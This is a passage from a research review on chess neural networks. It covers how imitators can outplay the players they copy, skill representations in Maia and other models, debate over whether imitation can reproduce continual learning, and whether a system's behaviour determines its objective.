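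Lomasov and colleagues used the same tools to look for human strategic ideas in the largest ChessBench network. They could detect these ideas with up to 85% accuracy in early layers, but typically only 50–65% by layer 15. They interpret this as a drift towards an alien way of representing chess. However, later layers may just drop information no longer needed to produce the output. Cruz offers a similar explanation for why future moves become harder to read from Leela's last layer.

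*Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence*, which examines how the network represents pinned pieces, comes closest to the Leela experiments. A simple probe detected pins far better than the same kind of probe did on an untrained network, and changing the activations along the direction associated with pins altered the network's predicted values. But a change of the same size had a larger effect along an almost unrelated direction, which represented only whether a king was in line with an enemy bishop, rook or queen. The network's recommended move also rarely changed, even when the predicted value did.

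Those controls matter for any future search for look-ahead in the ChessBench networks. A probe might find the next few moves of Stockfish's preferred line, and patching might change the predicted value, even if the network doesn't use that line to choose its move. The Leela experiments give stronger evidence of such use because they measured the probability of the correct move and compared the key squares and connections with many others. Researchers would also have to examine different parts of a ChessBench network, because the one that predicts move values receives one proposed move at a time and has no separate output for each pair of squares.

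## Whether the learner can outplay the players it copies

Some networks trained on human games play better than anyone whose games they learned from, although the networks trained on Stockfish's labels fall short of Stockfish.

### Averaging out mistakes

Suppose many players face the same position. Each plays the best move 60% of the time and each of four worse moves 10% of the time. A learner that predicts these players perfectly gives the five moves the same probabilities. If it picks moves at random according to those probabilities, it will play the best move 60% of the time, as the players do, but if it always picks the most likely move, it will play the best move every time.

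A program can also do something in between by setting a temperature. Hinton and colleagues used temperatures above one to flatten a teacher's probabilities, and temperatures below one sharpen them. At temperature τ, a move with probability p(a) gets the new probability

p(a)^(1/τ) / Σ p(b)^(1/τ),

where the sum covers all the moves. In the example, the best move's probability rises from 60% at τ = 1 to 90% at τ = 0.5 and 99.7% at τ = 0.25.

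In a harder position, the result depends on how the players' mistakes are distributed. Suppose each player finds the best move only 40% of the time. If the mistakes are split evenly among four other moves, at 15% each, the best move is still the most likely, so a program that always picks the most likely move will find it. If the players all make the same mistake the other 60% of the time, the program will always be wrong, which is worse than any of the players.

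Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tested whether a chess network could benefit from this effect. They trained three networks, each with 50 million weights, on Lichess games by players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. The networks learned to predict the written record of a game one character at a time, without seeing the board or the ratings. At a temperature of 0.001, which almost always selects the most likely output, the first two networks played at about 1500 against weakened versions of Stockfish. The first network's rating was about 500 points above that of the best players in its data, which implies an expected score of about 95% against them. Both networks surpassed their rating limits only at low temperatures.

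A short proof explains why the temperature matters. If each of k players is equally likely to supply the move in any position, a perfect learner's probabilities are the average of the players' probabilities. Its expected result R is then the average of theirs, which cannot exceed the best:

R(learner) = (1/k) Σ R(player i) ≤ max R(player i).

Lowering the temperature breaks this equality by shifting probability towards the moves that most players agree on. In games played by the first network, the lower temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, and by more than 5 points in some positions. The network also chose Stockfish's top move 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6%.

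The third network did not surpass its limit of 1500. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player who does so. In support, they found that players' choices in a given position varied less in the data with the higher limit. They could measure this only in positions with more than 100 recorded moves, which leaves out most of the middle game.

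The network's limits may also be part of the reason. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a network of the same size on similar records of games by players with an average rating of 1690. It scored 64% against a Stockfish setting rated at about 1300, and that score corresponds to a rating of about 1400. The two rating scales differ, so the comparison is rough, but a network of this size that is never given the board position may have difficulty playing much above 1500, whatever data it is trained on.

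Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors in this way is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert. Their result refutes the claim that a predictor can't outperform its best source, but it doesn't support the stronger possibility, which Yudkowsky's argument leaves open, that a predictor will produce ideas that none of its sources could have produced.

### Combining what different sources know

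Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, use the term "skill denoising" for the averaging of errors and distinguish it from two other ways a model can surpass its sources. They tested all three by training language models on text by simulated authors about a set of connected, invented facts. In the denoising test, each of 100 authors knew a random 20% of the facts and held random false beliefs about the rest. A model trained on their text answered over 80% of questions correctly when it gave its most likely answer. Each author was usually wrong, but their false answers varied so much that the true answer was generally the most common.

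Real authors often share misconceptions about subjects they don't know well, so the most common answer among all of them may be false. A learner can still surpass them through what Abreu and colleagues call skill selection, provided that people write more about what they know. If cryptographers write most of the text about cryptography, the likeliest answer will be theirs, even if most lawyers hold the same false belief. For two authors a and b, let r be an author's expected score on a question and g that author's share of the text about it. The learner can outperform both only if

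average of (r_a − r_b)(g_a − g_b) > 0

over the test questions, which means that the better-informed author tends to write more. With enough authors who wrote mainly about their own subjects, the model was nearly always right, even when each author knew only 1% of the facts.

In skill generalisation, no author knows the answer but the learner can work it out. One author might know who founded a company and another where that person was born, so a learner can combine the two facts to name the founder's birthplace. A model with a billion weights answered 34% of such questions correctly, compared with 20% for a method based on simple associations. When the model wrote out the intermediate fact first, its accuracy rose to over 60%. Abreu and colleagues point out that the problem then becomes one of selection again, because some author knew the answer to each step.

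All three routes depend on differences between sources, which a single deterministic engine cannot provide. Stockfish almost always chooses the same move in a given position, so a perfect predictor gives that move a probability close to 100%, and lowering the temperature changes almost nothing. If the move is a mistake, the learner will most likely make the same mistake, and more data of the same kind would not correct it. Zhang and colleagues prove that a learner can outperform a single source whose mistakes are random, because the source's choices then vary when the same position recurs.

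A network that cannot fit every label might average out some of Stockfish's erratic mistakes by treating similar positions alike. Any such gain was too small to make up for the ChessBench networks' own errors, since even the largest network played much worse than Stockfish.

### Predicting players of a given strength

The Maia networks learn to predict the moves of human chess players at particular levels, including their mistakes. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues, 2020) describes nine of them, each trained on 12 million Lichess games from one 100-point rating band, from 1100 to 1900. Maia plays the move to which its network assigns the highest probability, without searching ahead. Each version was most accurate for players near its own level, predicting a little over half of their moves.

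Engines did worse at this task, with Stockfish predicting at most about 41% of the moves. Its strongest versions predicted even weak players' moves better than most of its weaker versions did. So limiting an engine's search makes it easier to beat without making its mistakes humanlike.

Because Maia plays the most likely move, it also averages out mistakes. Lichess' *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* reports that each version plays above the level of its training games, and says this is because Maia is meant to make the average move. If that holds for the versions trained on players rated 1500 and above, the limit that Zhang and colleagues found at 1500 is not general. Maia also receives the position on the board, which their networks had to work out from the record of moves.

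*Maia-2* (2024) replaces the separate networks with one that takes both players' ratings as input. Changing the requested rating can change the move it plays in the same position, using the same weights. But requesting a higher rating does not always produce play at that level. In *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2025) trained a network called Allie on 91 million human games with the ratings included. When they set the rating to 2500 and had Allie play its most likely moves, it performed at only 2260 against opponents rated around 2500.

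Allie played better when it matched the requested rating to the opponent's and used a small tree search guided by its own predictions, searching more in positions where it predicted a person would think longer. It then performed at a rating of 2528 against the same class of opponent, although it had learned only from human games. Strong players often rely on calculation to choose their moves, and a single run of the network evidently did not reproduce enough of that calculation.

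### Estimating a player's skill from the game

A network can also infer a player's strength from the moves. Stronger and weaker players are likely to continue a game differently, so estimating strength helps with prediction. Karvonen's network received no ratings, but Karvonen trained a probe on its activations to classify White as rated below 1550 or above 2050. The probe was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% for a probe on a network with random weights.

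To test whether the network uses this estimate, Karvonen averaged its activations over 2,000 games by strong players and subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak ones. Adding this "skill vector" to the activations during play should make the network predict the moves of a stronger player, and subtracting it should make the network predict those of a weaker one. The table shows the network's score over 5,000 games against the lowest level of Stockfish, counting a draw as half a win.

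| Start of the game | Unaltered | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard position | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

Subtracting the vector made the network much weaker, though over 98% of its moves were still legal. Adding it helped little in ordinary games, perhaps because the network was already playing about as well as it could, but multiplied the score by 2.6 in games that began with random moves. Karvonen's explanation is that the random moves led the network to represent the players as weak, and so to predict weak moves. The probe classified 99.4% of these games as low-skill, although a probe trained on ordinary games may be unreliable in such unusual positions. The improved score is better evidence, because adding the same vector in every position could hardly have given the network new chess skill, so the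 skill must already have been in the weights.

### Knowledge that a low rating leaves unused

*Playing Dumb* uses Maia-2 to examine in more detail what knowledge a network has when it plays weakly. The researchers collected 1.15 million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at its lowest setting, for players rated below 1100, but finds the best move at some higher setting and every setting above it. They defined a blunder as a move that lowers the chances of winning by more than 10 percentage points. A low rating setting might either remove the knowledge needed to find the best move or leave it in place but reduce its influence on the move.

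The researchers first trained probes to detect 172 features of a position, such as a fork, a pinned piece, or a piece on a given square with more attackers than defenders. The probes averaged about 96% accuracy at every rating setting. Probes trained at the highest setting were still about 93% accurate at the lowest, so the network represents these features in much the same way at every rating. It represents a threat to a piece even when it is predicting the moves of a player who will ignore that threat.

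They then retrained only the last layer, which converts the network's internal state into a score for each move and contains 8.2% of the weights. For each of 71 features, they trained a separate version of this layer on positions where the best move deals with the feature but the network's move at its lowest rating setting does not. At ratings below 1200, the network then chose the best move in 82.8% of new positions of the same kind, up from 14.4%. Since the earlier layers did not change, the network's internal state at low ratings must already have contained the information needed for these moves.

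The new layers might have learned to compensate for peculiarities of the low-rating states, so the researchers also trained versions using only states from the highest setting. These versions still chose the best move 80.0% of the time on states from ratings below 1200.

These figures overstate the hidden playing strength at the low settings. Each new layer specialises in positions where one known feature is decisive, but a player has to work out which feature matters. On positions where other features were decisive, the new layers did worse on average than the original in every rating band except the lowest. The experiment therefore recovered many specific good decisions without producing a better general player.

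In another test, the researchers amplified internal features associated with the relevant fact about the position, without changing the model's weights. The share of best moves at ratings below 1200 rose to 42.7%, while amplifying random features raised it only to 16.3%. The probes' accuracy hardly changed. This smaller improvement is useful evidence because the researchers did not retrain the part of the model that chooses moves.

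All 172 features concern the current board, so the results do not show whether a low rating also leaves the ability to look ahead intact. They also do not identify the mechanism that makes the network play weakly. The rating enters Maia-2 through the attention calculations in both of its transformer layers, and the last layer, which the researchers retrained, is the same for every rating.

### How a higher rating changes the computation

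Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, studied what the rating does inside Maia-3, a later network with eight layers of 16 attention heads. The network represents a rating as a mixture of two learned vectors, one for weak play and one for strong play. Litman set the rating to 19 values between 700 and 2500. At each, he removed the output of one head at a time and measured the change in a particular move's raw score. If m(l) is the total effect of the heads in layer l, their average depth is

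Σ l × m(l) / Σ m(l).

Litman began with forks that attack the king and queen together, in positions where the network preferred the fork at every rating. As the rating rose from 700 to 2500, the average depth increased by 0.88 layers for knight forks and by 0.52 to 0.55 for forks by pawns, bishops and rooks. The average depth increased at each of the 18 rating steps for all four pieces.

As the rating rose, blunders became less probable, but the computation behind their scores also moved deeper, by 0.21 to 0.32 layers. Growing confidence in a good move therefore does not explain the shift. Longer look-ahead alone does not explain it either, since the shift was about the same for checkmates in one, two and three moves.

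The movement came mostly from later heads gaining influence. One head in an early layer contributed about the same amount to forks at every rating. For knight forks, the effects of two later heads grew four- to eightfold, until they accounted for 30% of the total. One of these heads connects squares a knight's move apart and seems to respond most to squares from which a knight could attack two valuable pieces. Litman suggests that the early head does basic work needed at every rating, while the model draws on more specialised heads at high ratings.

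This complicates the account in *Playing Dumb*, in which a low rating leaves the relevant knowledge in place. A network may represent basic facts about the board at every rating but use specialised computations less when predicting a weak player. Litman's method cannot show whether those later heads compute less at low ratings or whether the rest of the network gives their output less weight. The two studies also used different networks, and Litman's main test covered only forks that the network found even at a rating of 700.

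### What weak play means for the three views

The Maia results fit the simulator account well, with each rating corresponding to a character. They also show that a network can have skill even if it only models the players. The same weights can produce a beginner's blunder or the best move, depending on whose move the network is predicting, so a weak move doesn't show that the network lacks the skill to find a better one.

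Maia-2 closely resembles Yudkowsky's actress, who predicts drunks while staying sober. When the network predicts that a beginner will overlook a threat, it still represents that threat, which the beginner may well not have noticed. Its internal state therefore differs from the beginner's, at least in this respect. This is a difference in knowledge of the board and is not evidence about whether the network has motives of its own.

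For Byrnes, the results support the claim that a model's competence comes from the sources it copies, since Maia and Allie learned their good moves from human games. They also suggest that habits learned from one group of players need not affect all of a network's play, since a tendency to ignore threats can appear at one rating but not at another.

A network trained only on Stockfish's labels isn't learning to predict weaker players, so its bad moves are more likely to reflect a lack of skill. They could still have another cause. In some puzzles, for example, Leela's network favored the right move in a middle layer but output a safer one.

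## Whether the learner can copy the teacher's way of learning

A network trained on Leela's moves can copy the skill that Leela gained by playing against itself. If it also copied Leela's way of learning, it could keep improving after its own training ended, even at tasks for which it had never seen expert play. In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026), Byrnes argues that this will not happen on any useful scale. Researchers working on algorithm distillation are trying to make it happen.

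### Byrnes's argument from fixed weights

Byrnes uses "real" continual learning only for processes that permanently change a system, build new knowledge on old, and discover things that nobody has demonstrated. One example is the deep Q-network, which starts from random weights, learns Atari games by trial and error, and can become very good without an expert to copy. Human careers are another example, since no set of notes could replace the 20 years in which a 15-year-old becomes a world expert.

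Suppose a transformer learns to predict the moves of a deep Q-network as the network improves at the game Breakout over a million steps. Developers then freeze the transformer's weights and let it play. Byrnes does not expect the transformer to keep improving over another ten million moves until it plays far better than anything in its data.

The reason is that two learning algorithms are involved. One adjusts the transformer's weights and stops when imitation training ends. The other adjusts the teacher's Q-network weights as the teacher plays. To continue where the teacher left off, the transformer would have to reproduce the effects of millions of further adjustments using only its activations. An ideal predictor with unlimited computing power could consider every possible program, find the teacher's learning algorithm among them and run it. Training a real transformer can only find the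 fixed-weight transformer that best imitates the teacher. Byrnes concludes that the only practical way to learn what millions of updates would produce is to perform them, in which case the improvement comes from the code that performs the updates, not from imitation.

Byrnes accepts that activations can imitate a few weight updates. A language model might therefore match what a group of geniuses could work out in a minute, but not in a century. It might also imitate a person before and after a month of studying category theory, but not imitate the learning in a way that extends to years spent building a new field.

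Byrnes illustrates this with a language model that is trained on text with all linear algebra removed, then given linear algebra textbooks in its context. He predicts that the model could not answer hard questions that go beyond the books. The concepts build on one another, since eigenvectors make no sense without matrix multiplication, or matrix multiplication without matrices. A human student's brain changes over weeks of study, so sentences that were once gibberish become clear. The model's weights stay the same as it reads, and it has only one pass through its layers to make sense of the whole chain of concepts before it writes its first word.

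### Training on whole learning histories

Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, trained transformers on records of other systems learning. They ran a reinforcement learning algorithm separately on each of many tasks and saved its observations, actions and rewards, from the first clumsy attempts until it had mastered the task. A transformer then learned to predict each action from a stretch of the record covering several episodes, or attempts at the task. The loss is that of behavioural cloning, summed over tasks n and time steps t:

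L = −Σₙ Σₜ ln P(action | earlier history, current observation).

The source algorithm improves during the record, so to predict its actions well, the transformer must estimate how skilled the recent play was and predict slightly better play. If it does the same when the context contains its own attempts, its play should improve.

| Environment | Task | Source algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit | Choose 100 times among ten options with unknown payoffs | Upper confidence bound (UCB) |
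| Dark Room | Find a hidden goal on a grid, seeing only one's own coordinates | A3C, with 100 copies acting in parallel |
| Dark Key-to-Door | Find an invisible key, then an invisible door | A3C, with 100 copies acting in parallel |
| Watermaze | Find a hidden platform in a 3D maze from images | A deep Q-network, with 16 copies acting in parallel |

For each test, the transformer began a new task with an empty context and fixed weights. Its observations, actions and rewards entered the context, and the oldest dropped out once the context was full. The researchers measured its reward in each episode, over 1,000 episodes on the grids and 160 in Watermaze. The transformer improved in all the environments. Transformers trained only on expert play, with equally long contexts, mostly did not, so a long context alone does not explain the improvement. The context had to hold two to four episodes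 for the transformer to become nearly optimal.

The transformer also needed less experience than its source to reach a good level, largely because of how the researchers recorded the histories. In the grid worlds, 100 copies of the agent shared what they learned, but each copy's record contained only its own episodes, so it showed much faster improvement per episode than a lone agent could achieve. In another experiment, Laskin and colleagues used a single agent and kept every tenth episode, which cut 2,000 episodes to 200. The transformer again learned faster than the source. To match the recorded pace on a new task, it had to learn more from each episode, but it could use what it already knew about that family of tasks, while the source started from nothing each time. The source still performed slightly better in the end.

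### What the small tasks require

Sam Marks objected in *Caution when interpreting DeepMind's In-context RL paper* (2022) that the training and test tasks were almost identical. Dark Room tasks differ only in which of 81 squares holds the goal. A transformer could do well by moving more or less at random until it earned a reward, then returning to the same square in later episodes. That rule would be useless for any other kind of task. Marks also suggested that training on expert play failed because every expert episode ended in success, so the transformer never learned to respond to failure.

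The number of training tasks the transformer needed fits this reading. Dark Key-to-Door has 81 × 81 = 6,561 combinations of key and door positions. Transformers trained on 18 or fewer combinations did not improve on new ones, those trained on 37 to 151 improved somewhat, and the best were trained on 1,212 or 2,424. With 1,212 training tasks, each square holds the key about 15 times on average, so most test tasks are new combinations of key and door positions that each appeared in training.

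The bandit experiment is better evidence that the transformer acquired a way of learning. During training, the rewards were usually under odd-numbered options, but in the test they were usually under even-numbered ones. The transformer still did nearly as well as UCB. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that improvement on such a reversed task cannot come from memorising the training tasks.

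But UCB, the rule the transformer learned, is simple. It takes each option's average payoff so far, adds a bonus for options it has rarely tried, and picks the highest total. Its next choice depends only on counts and averages, which a transformer can compute from the history in a few layers. A deep Q-network's next move depends on its current weights, which come from a long chain of updates, each starting from the weights the previous one produced. Success with UCB is little evidence that a transformer can reproduce that chain of updates.

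Ma, Zheng and Xiao (2026), in *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation*, derive what a perfect learner would do. If x is the history so far and M a possible task, then

P(action | x) = Σ P(M | x) × P(action | x, M),

where the sum covers the training tasks and the last term is the source algorithm's own probability for the action. The perfect learner estimates which task it faces and acts as the source would at that point in its learning. The formula has the same form as Andreas's sum over possible authors of a text. It applies only to histories that the source could have produced on those tasks, so it promises nothing about a new kind of task or a later stage of learning. It also leaves open whether the network runs the source's algorithm or recalls what worked on similar tasks.

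Opinions of research on in-context reinforcement learning differ sharply. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the work of Laskin and colleagues a milestone and its generalisation to unfamiliar tasks remarkable. Byrnes, after reading several of the papers, thinks that researchers have not separated learning a strategy from learning how to learn. For example, someone who watches a friend spend an hour defeating an enemy in a video game may then do it in five minutes because they have seen the enemy's weak point, without having learned anything about how to find weak points.

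### Larger worlds and longer histories

*Vintix* (2025) extended algorithm distillation to several domains with a single model. The model improved until it reached its demonstrators' level on the training tasks, and it adapted to controlled variations of them. But the researchers made the training histories by adding random noise to skilled demonstrators' actions and gradually reducing it, so the histories showed improvement even though no system was learning. A model can predict such histories without learning how to discover a better strategy.

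In *Vintix II* (2026), Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues describe the earlier model's results on unseen tasks as limited. They trained a new model, with 928 million weights, on 209 tasks to predict the action a skilled demonstrator would take, given a jumble of better and worse experience from the same task. They then tested it on 46 new tasks with expert demonstrations in its context. In four of the ten domains, it scored between 78% and 102% of the demonstrator's level. This is a large advance in adapting to new tasks, but the model did not have to discover the solutions because it was given expert demonstrations.

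The quality of the histories also limits the learner. *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for In-Context Model-Based Planning* (2025) notes that these learners tend to repeat their source's inefficient behaviour. As a remedy, its learner also predicts the effects of actions and uses those predictions to plan. In *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) examine learners trained on the histories of an algorithm that seeks rewards while limiting unwanted behaviour such as speeding. In two simulated running tasks, the learner's total reward stayed below zero in every episode, and in a driving task it rarely reached the goal. Kwon and colleagues write that the learner "can only learn the behavior its histories show". They replaced the learning algorithm with a teacher they designed, which searches for the goal and then switches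 to an expert's behaviour.

The learner also loses whatever drops out of its context. Ma and colleagues added a second transformer that repeatedly compresses older history into a small, fixed-size memory. They tested it on a bandit task with a long interruption halfway through. An ordinary transformer with a short context had to explore again from scratch after the interruption. The version with compressed memory, trained with interruptions of 50 steps, still matched UCB after interruptions of 200, while a transformer with a long context did much worse. On robot-arm tasks, the compressed version generally matched or beat ordinary algorithm distillation while using 7% of the computation per action. These tasks were narrow, since each model learned one type of movement with varying object and goal positions.

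### How much a network can learn from its context

The best evidence that a model with fixed weights can learn substantially comes from one that was not trained to copy a learner. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026), in *Learning to Learn a Language*, trained a network with 300 million weights on 150 billion bytes of synthetic data. Each sequence came from a new, randomly generated program, and none of the data contained human language. To predict a sequence well, the network had to work out the program's patterns from the sequence itself.

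They then froze the weights and gave the network Wikipedia text in six languages. At first it needed eight bits per byte, the same as random guessing. After a million bytes, it needed between 0.9 and 2.4, depending on the language. It also learned from examples to continue a count and to compare three-digit numbers. On source code it averaged 1.54 bits per byte, compared with 1.82 for PPMd, a standard compression program that adapts to the data as it goes.

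This is evidence against any general claim that a frozen network can't learn much that is new, but it is weaker evidence about Byrnes's linear algebra example. A predictor can save many bits by learning spelling, common phrases and sentence patterns, and Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich did not test whether the network could build one difficult concept on another.

### Whether written notes add enough steps

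In a transformer, information moves from lower layers to higher ones, so layer 4 at the 72nd token can't use what layer 7 computed at the 12th. A commenter on Byrnes's post inferred that the number of gradient descent steps a transformer can imitate in one pass is at most proportional to its number of layers, however long its context. The commenter attributed this limit to the transformer's design rather than to imitation, and thought that a network with the right recurrent memory, updated repeatedly as it reads, might avoid it. Byrnes agrees that a large enough memory could in principle stand in for another network's weights, but doubts that training would ever find such a solution or that it would run without wasting a huge amount of computation.

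Several readers replied that language models can already get around the limit by writing text. Each token a model writes carries a result from its last layer back to its first, so a model with 100 layers that writes 10,000 tokens runs a million layers in sequence. One commenter suggested that a model studying linear algebra could write itself an explanation of matrices and then build on it. The activations it stores for that text would take the place of changed weights.

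One difficulty is that a token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most 17 bits, whereas a single weight update can change billions of numbers. A separate objection, from Byrnes, is that the model's notes are just more text in its context, alongside textbooks that already explain matrices, and on each pass the model has to interpret both with its original weights. If no textbook could explain eigenvectors to it in one pass, its own notes couldn't either. A student's notes are useful to her because she has changed while writing them. If she received the same notes before the course, she would still need the weeks of study.

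The commenter agreed that this follows if no text could work, but doubted that premise. Reinforcement learning might train a model to write explanations suited to its own early layers, notice when one fails and try another. The commenter also doubted that AI needs to invent anything as deep as linear algebra to automate AI research, because existing fields supply most of the concepts.

Stored activations spare the model from repeating all its earlier work, which weakens the comparison to a reader who starts afresh at every word, but they don't remove the limit on depth. If a concept first forms at layer 60, later tokens can use it only above that layer unless the model writes it out in text. Settling the dispute therefore requires knowing how much of a new concept a model can express in text that its lower layers can interpret, which nobody in the exchange had measured.

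### Building a learning algorithm into the imitator

Another critic proposed an imitator that keeps changing its weights. Training it to match a teacher's outputs over time would also teach it how to update itself. Byrnes accepts this in principle. If engineers wrote down a family of learning algorithms with adjustable settings, imitation could find the settings that best match the teacher. But even ambitious searches over learning algorithms have covered only about 100 bits' worth of possibilities, far less than the information in a learning algorithm's code, so the engineers would have to supply most of the algorithm themselves.

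Byrnes and the critic therefore disagree less than the title of Byrnes's post suggests. The critic thinks imitation could improve a learning algorithm that is already good, while Byrnes denies that imitation could supply one to a network with fixed weights. The networks trained on Stockfish's or Leela's outputs have fixed weights, so Byrnes's claim covers them.

### Experiments that could decide the larger claim

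The experiments show that a transformer with fixed weights can acquire simple learning rules and use them on new tasks in small worlds. Byrnes suggests testing for more than this by ending the training records well before the teacher has mastered a task, then checking whether the learner goes on to surpass everything in them. Laskin and colleagues could not observe this because they ran each source algorithm until it converged, so the records already contained excellent play.

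A chess version could train the learner on records of Leela's training, from random play up to a rating of 1500. The learner would then play with fixed weights and its own recent games in context. If its rating rose steadily to 2000 through ideas absent from the records, it would probably have copied part of how Leela learns. The researchers would have to rule out gains from averaging out mistakes, which lifted Zhang and colleagues' network far above the players in its data. Those gains should appear from the first game, whereas learning should raise the rating gradually.

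Marks would look for transfer to a different kind of task, such as a Dark Room learner working out how to collect keys and unlock boxes. One of Byrnes's critics pointed to OmniRL, which comes closer. According to *ICR-RL* (2025), OmniRL was trained on a vast range of randomly generated worlds and adapts to new ones through its context alone, but only where the situations and actions are discrete. Such variety probably matters. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) concludes that the mix of training histories is the critical design choice for these systems, and cites evidence that the training data affect whether a model memorises, recognises a familiar system or really learns from its context.

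Researchers could also try a version of the linear algebra experiment on models trained only on old text. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) lists several, with cutoff dates from 1875 to 1930 and up to 13 billion weights. Linear algebra is too old, but the theory of computation, which dates from the 1930s, would work. If such a model were given the textbooks and then solved problems well beyond them, that would be strong evidence against Byrnes's prediction. A failure would be harder to interpret, because a model of that size may also do poorly on mathematics it did see in training.

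## Whether outputs determine an objective

The ChessBench players sometimes fail to win from clearly winning positions. In a game against a person rated 2145, the smallest network could have forced checkmate in three moves, starting with a knight check on h6. It gave check on d6 instead, which forced checkmate in five. Both moves win if the right ones follow, but nothing makes the network continue the line it has begun, so it may switch to a different one on its next turn.

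### Won games left unfinished

Ruoss and colleagues attribute this to the labels. When Stockfish finds a forced checkmate, it reports the number of moves instead of a score, and the researchers converted all these reports to a 100% chance of winning. They also sorted the percentages into only 128 bins, so any advantage above about 13 pawns falls in the top bin too. Tiny errors in the network's predictions therefore decide which winning move the program plays. The network receives only the current position, so it has no record of an earlier plan. Every extra move is another chance to blunder. With a 1% risk per move, for example, 40 unnecessary moves would bring a 33% risk of at least one blunder, and the program can draw or even lose as a result.

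The researchers' workaround relied on the teacher, Stockfish. When the network gave its top five moves a winning chance above 99% and Stockfish's evaluation confirmed this, the program played whichever of the five Stockfish ranked highest. A second fix dealt with repetition, since a game is a draw if the same position occurs three times. The program assigned a value of 50% to any move that would cause such a draw, but it still could not plan ahead to avoid being forced into one.

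The labels omitted the preference for quicker wins that the learner seems to lack, so its play does not establish that it can reach winning positions without having the objective of winning. A network that learned the labels perfectly would give mate in three and mate in five the same value, because training penalises any difference. Training on best moves would not have helped, because Ruoss and colleagues chose the best move by comparing the same percentages and broke ties arbitrarily. The recorded move in a won position therefore need not be the quickest win.

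A system can also have the objective of winning without preferring to win quickly. If a win is worth 1 whenever it comes, a player can keep putting off checkmate while holding a won position. A discount removes this indifference. If each move of delay multiplies the value of a win by 0.99, mate in three is worth 0.970 and mate in five 0.951. Leela's developers gave their network an extra output, the "moves left head", that predicts how many half-moves remain in the game (Haque, 2021).

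A later model finishes its games without help from Stockfish. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer with 2.7 billion weights to predict move values and then the move that Stockfish chose. They describe this as teaching the model to break ties, and report that it reliably finishes games when it has a decisive advantage. A transformer can evidently learn to finish games when the labels contain the necessary information, but this does not show that the model has the objective of winning, since copying Stockfish's choices would be enough.

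If an objective is an outcome that behaviour is organised to bring about, the original player's objective is better described as keeping the predicted chance of winning high than as winning. Both objectives lead to the same moves until the predicted chance is close to 100%. This description applies to the network together with the program that picks the highest-value move.

### Many rewards for one behaviour

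Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring a system's reward, a numerical statement of its objective, from its behaviour. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) characterises all the rewards for which a given policy, or rule for choosing actions, is optimal. There is always more than one, including a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy equally good.

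Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, had already found a large family of rewards that lead to the same behaviour. Let Φ be a "potential", a function that assigns any number to each state, and let γ be the discount factor, which reduces the value of later rewards. Adding

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from state s to state s′ leaves the optimal policy unchanged. This is called reward shaping.

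Suppose a system at A can go to C directly or through B. Let γ = 0.9, Φ(A) = 4, Φ(B) = 10 and Φ(C) = 0. The table compares an original reward, the same reward after shaping, and an unrelated reward given only for reaching B.

| | Original reward | Shaped reward | Reward for B only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to C | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| A to B | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| B to C | 8 | −2 | 0 |
| Total, straight to C | 5 | 1 | 0 |
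| Total, through B to C | 7.2 | 3.2 | 5 |
| Total, if the way out of B is blocked | 0 | −4 | 5 |

The original and shaped rewards both favour the route through B by 2.2, although they reward different steps. The original rewards reaching C. The shaped one rewards reaching B and penalises going on to C, so it might seem to describe a system that likes B and dislikes C. The margin is the same because the potentials of intermediate states cancel, so the shaping terms add up to −4 on either route.

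The last row shows that the ambiguity created by shaping is fairly harmless. If the way out of B is blocked, the shaped reward subtracts 1 for every step spent there. The best choice under both the original and shaped rewards is then to go straight to C, while under the third reward it is still B. Shaping preserves the optimal policy however the states are connected. According to the lecture notes *Inverse RL*, no other addition to the reward does this for every possible set of connections.

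If an objective is defined by how behaviour changes when the route to a goal changes, two rewards that differ only by shaping are the same objective. Two rewards that favour the same actions in one environment can still be different objectives. Observing a system in more environments helps to distinguish such rewards, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) cites two studies that reduced the ambiguity by combining behaviour from several tasks.

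In chess, adding shaping bonuses for extra pieces to a reward for winning does not change which moves are optimal. A player that valued pieces for their own sake would often choose the same moves, but it would not sacrifice its queen to give checkmate. ChessBench includes positions where such sacrifices are best, so its labels are evidence against a pure preference for pieces, but they do not distinguish a preference for winning from a preference for staying in a won position.

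### Teachers that may be irrational

These results assume that the teacher acts optimally, but Stockfish makes mistakes, and people make many more. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, therefore separate a reward R from a planner p, which turns a reward into a policy and includes any biases or limits in the reasoning. An observer who knows the whole policy π knows only that

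p(R) = π.

For any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy when given that reward. Stockfish's moves fit a planner that always plays those moves, whatever the reward. They also fit a planner that always takes the largest immediate reward, paired with a reward of 1 for each move Stockfish makes. A third fit is a planner that minimizes its total reward, paired with a reward for losing.

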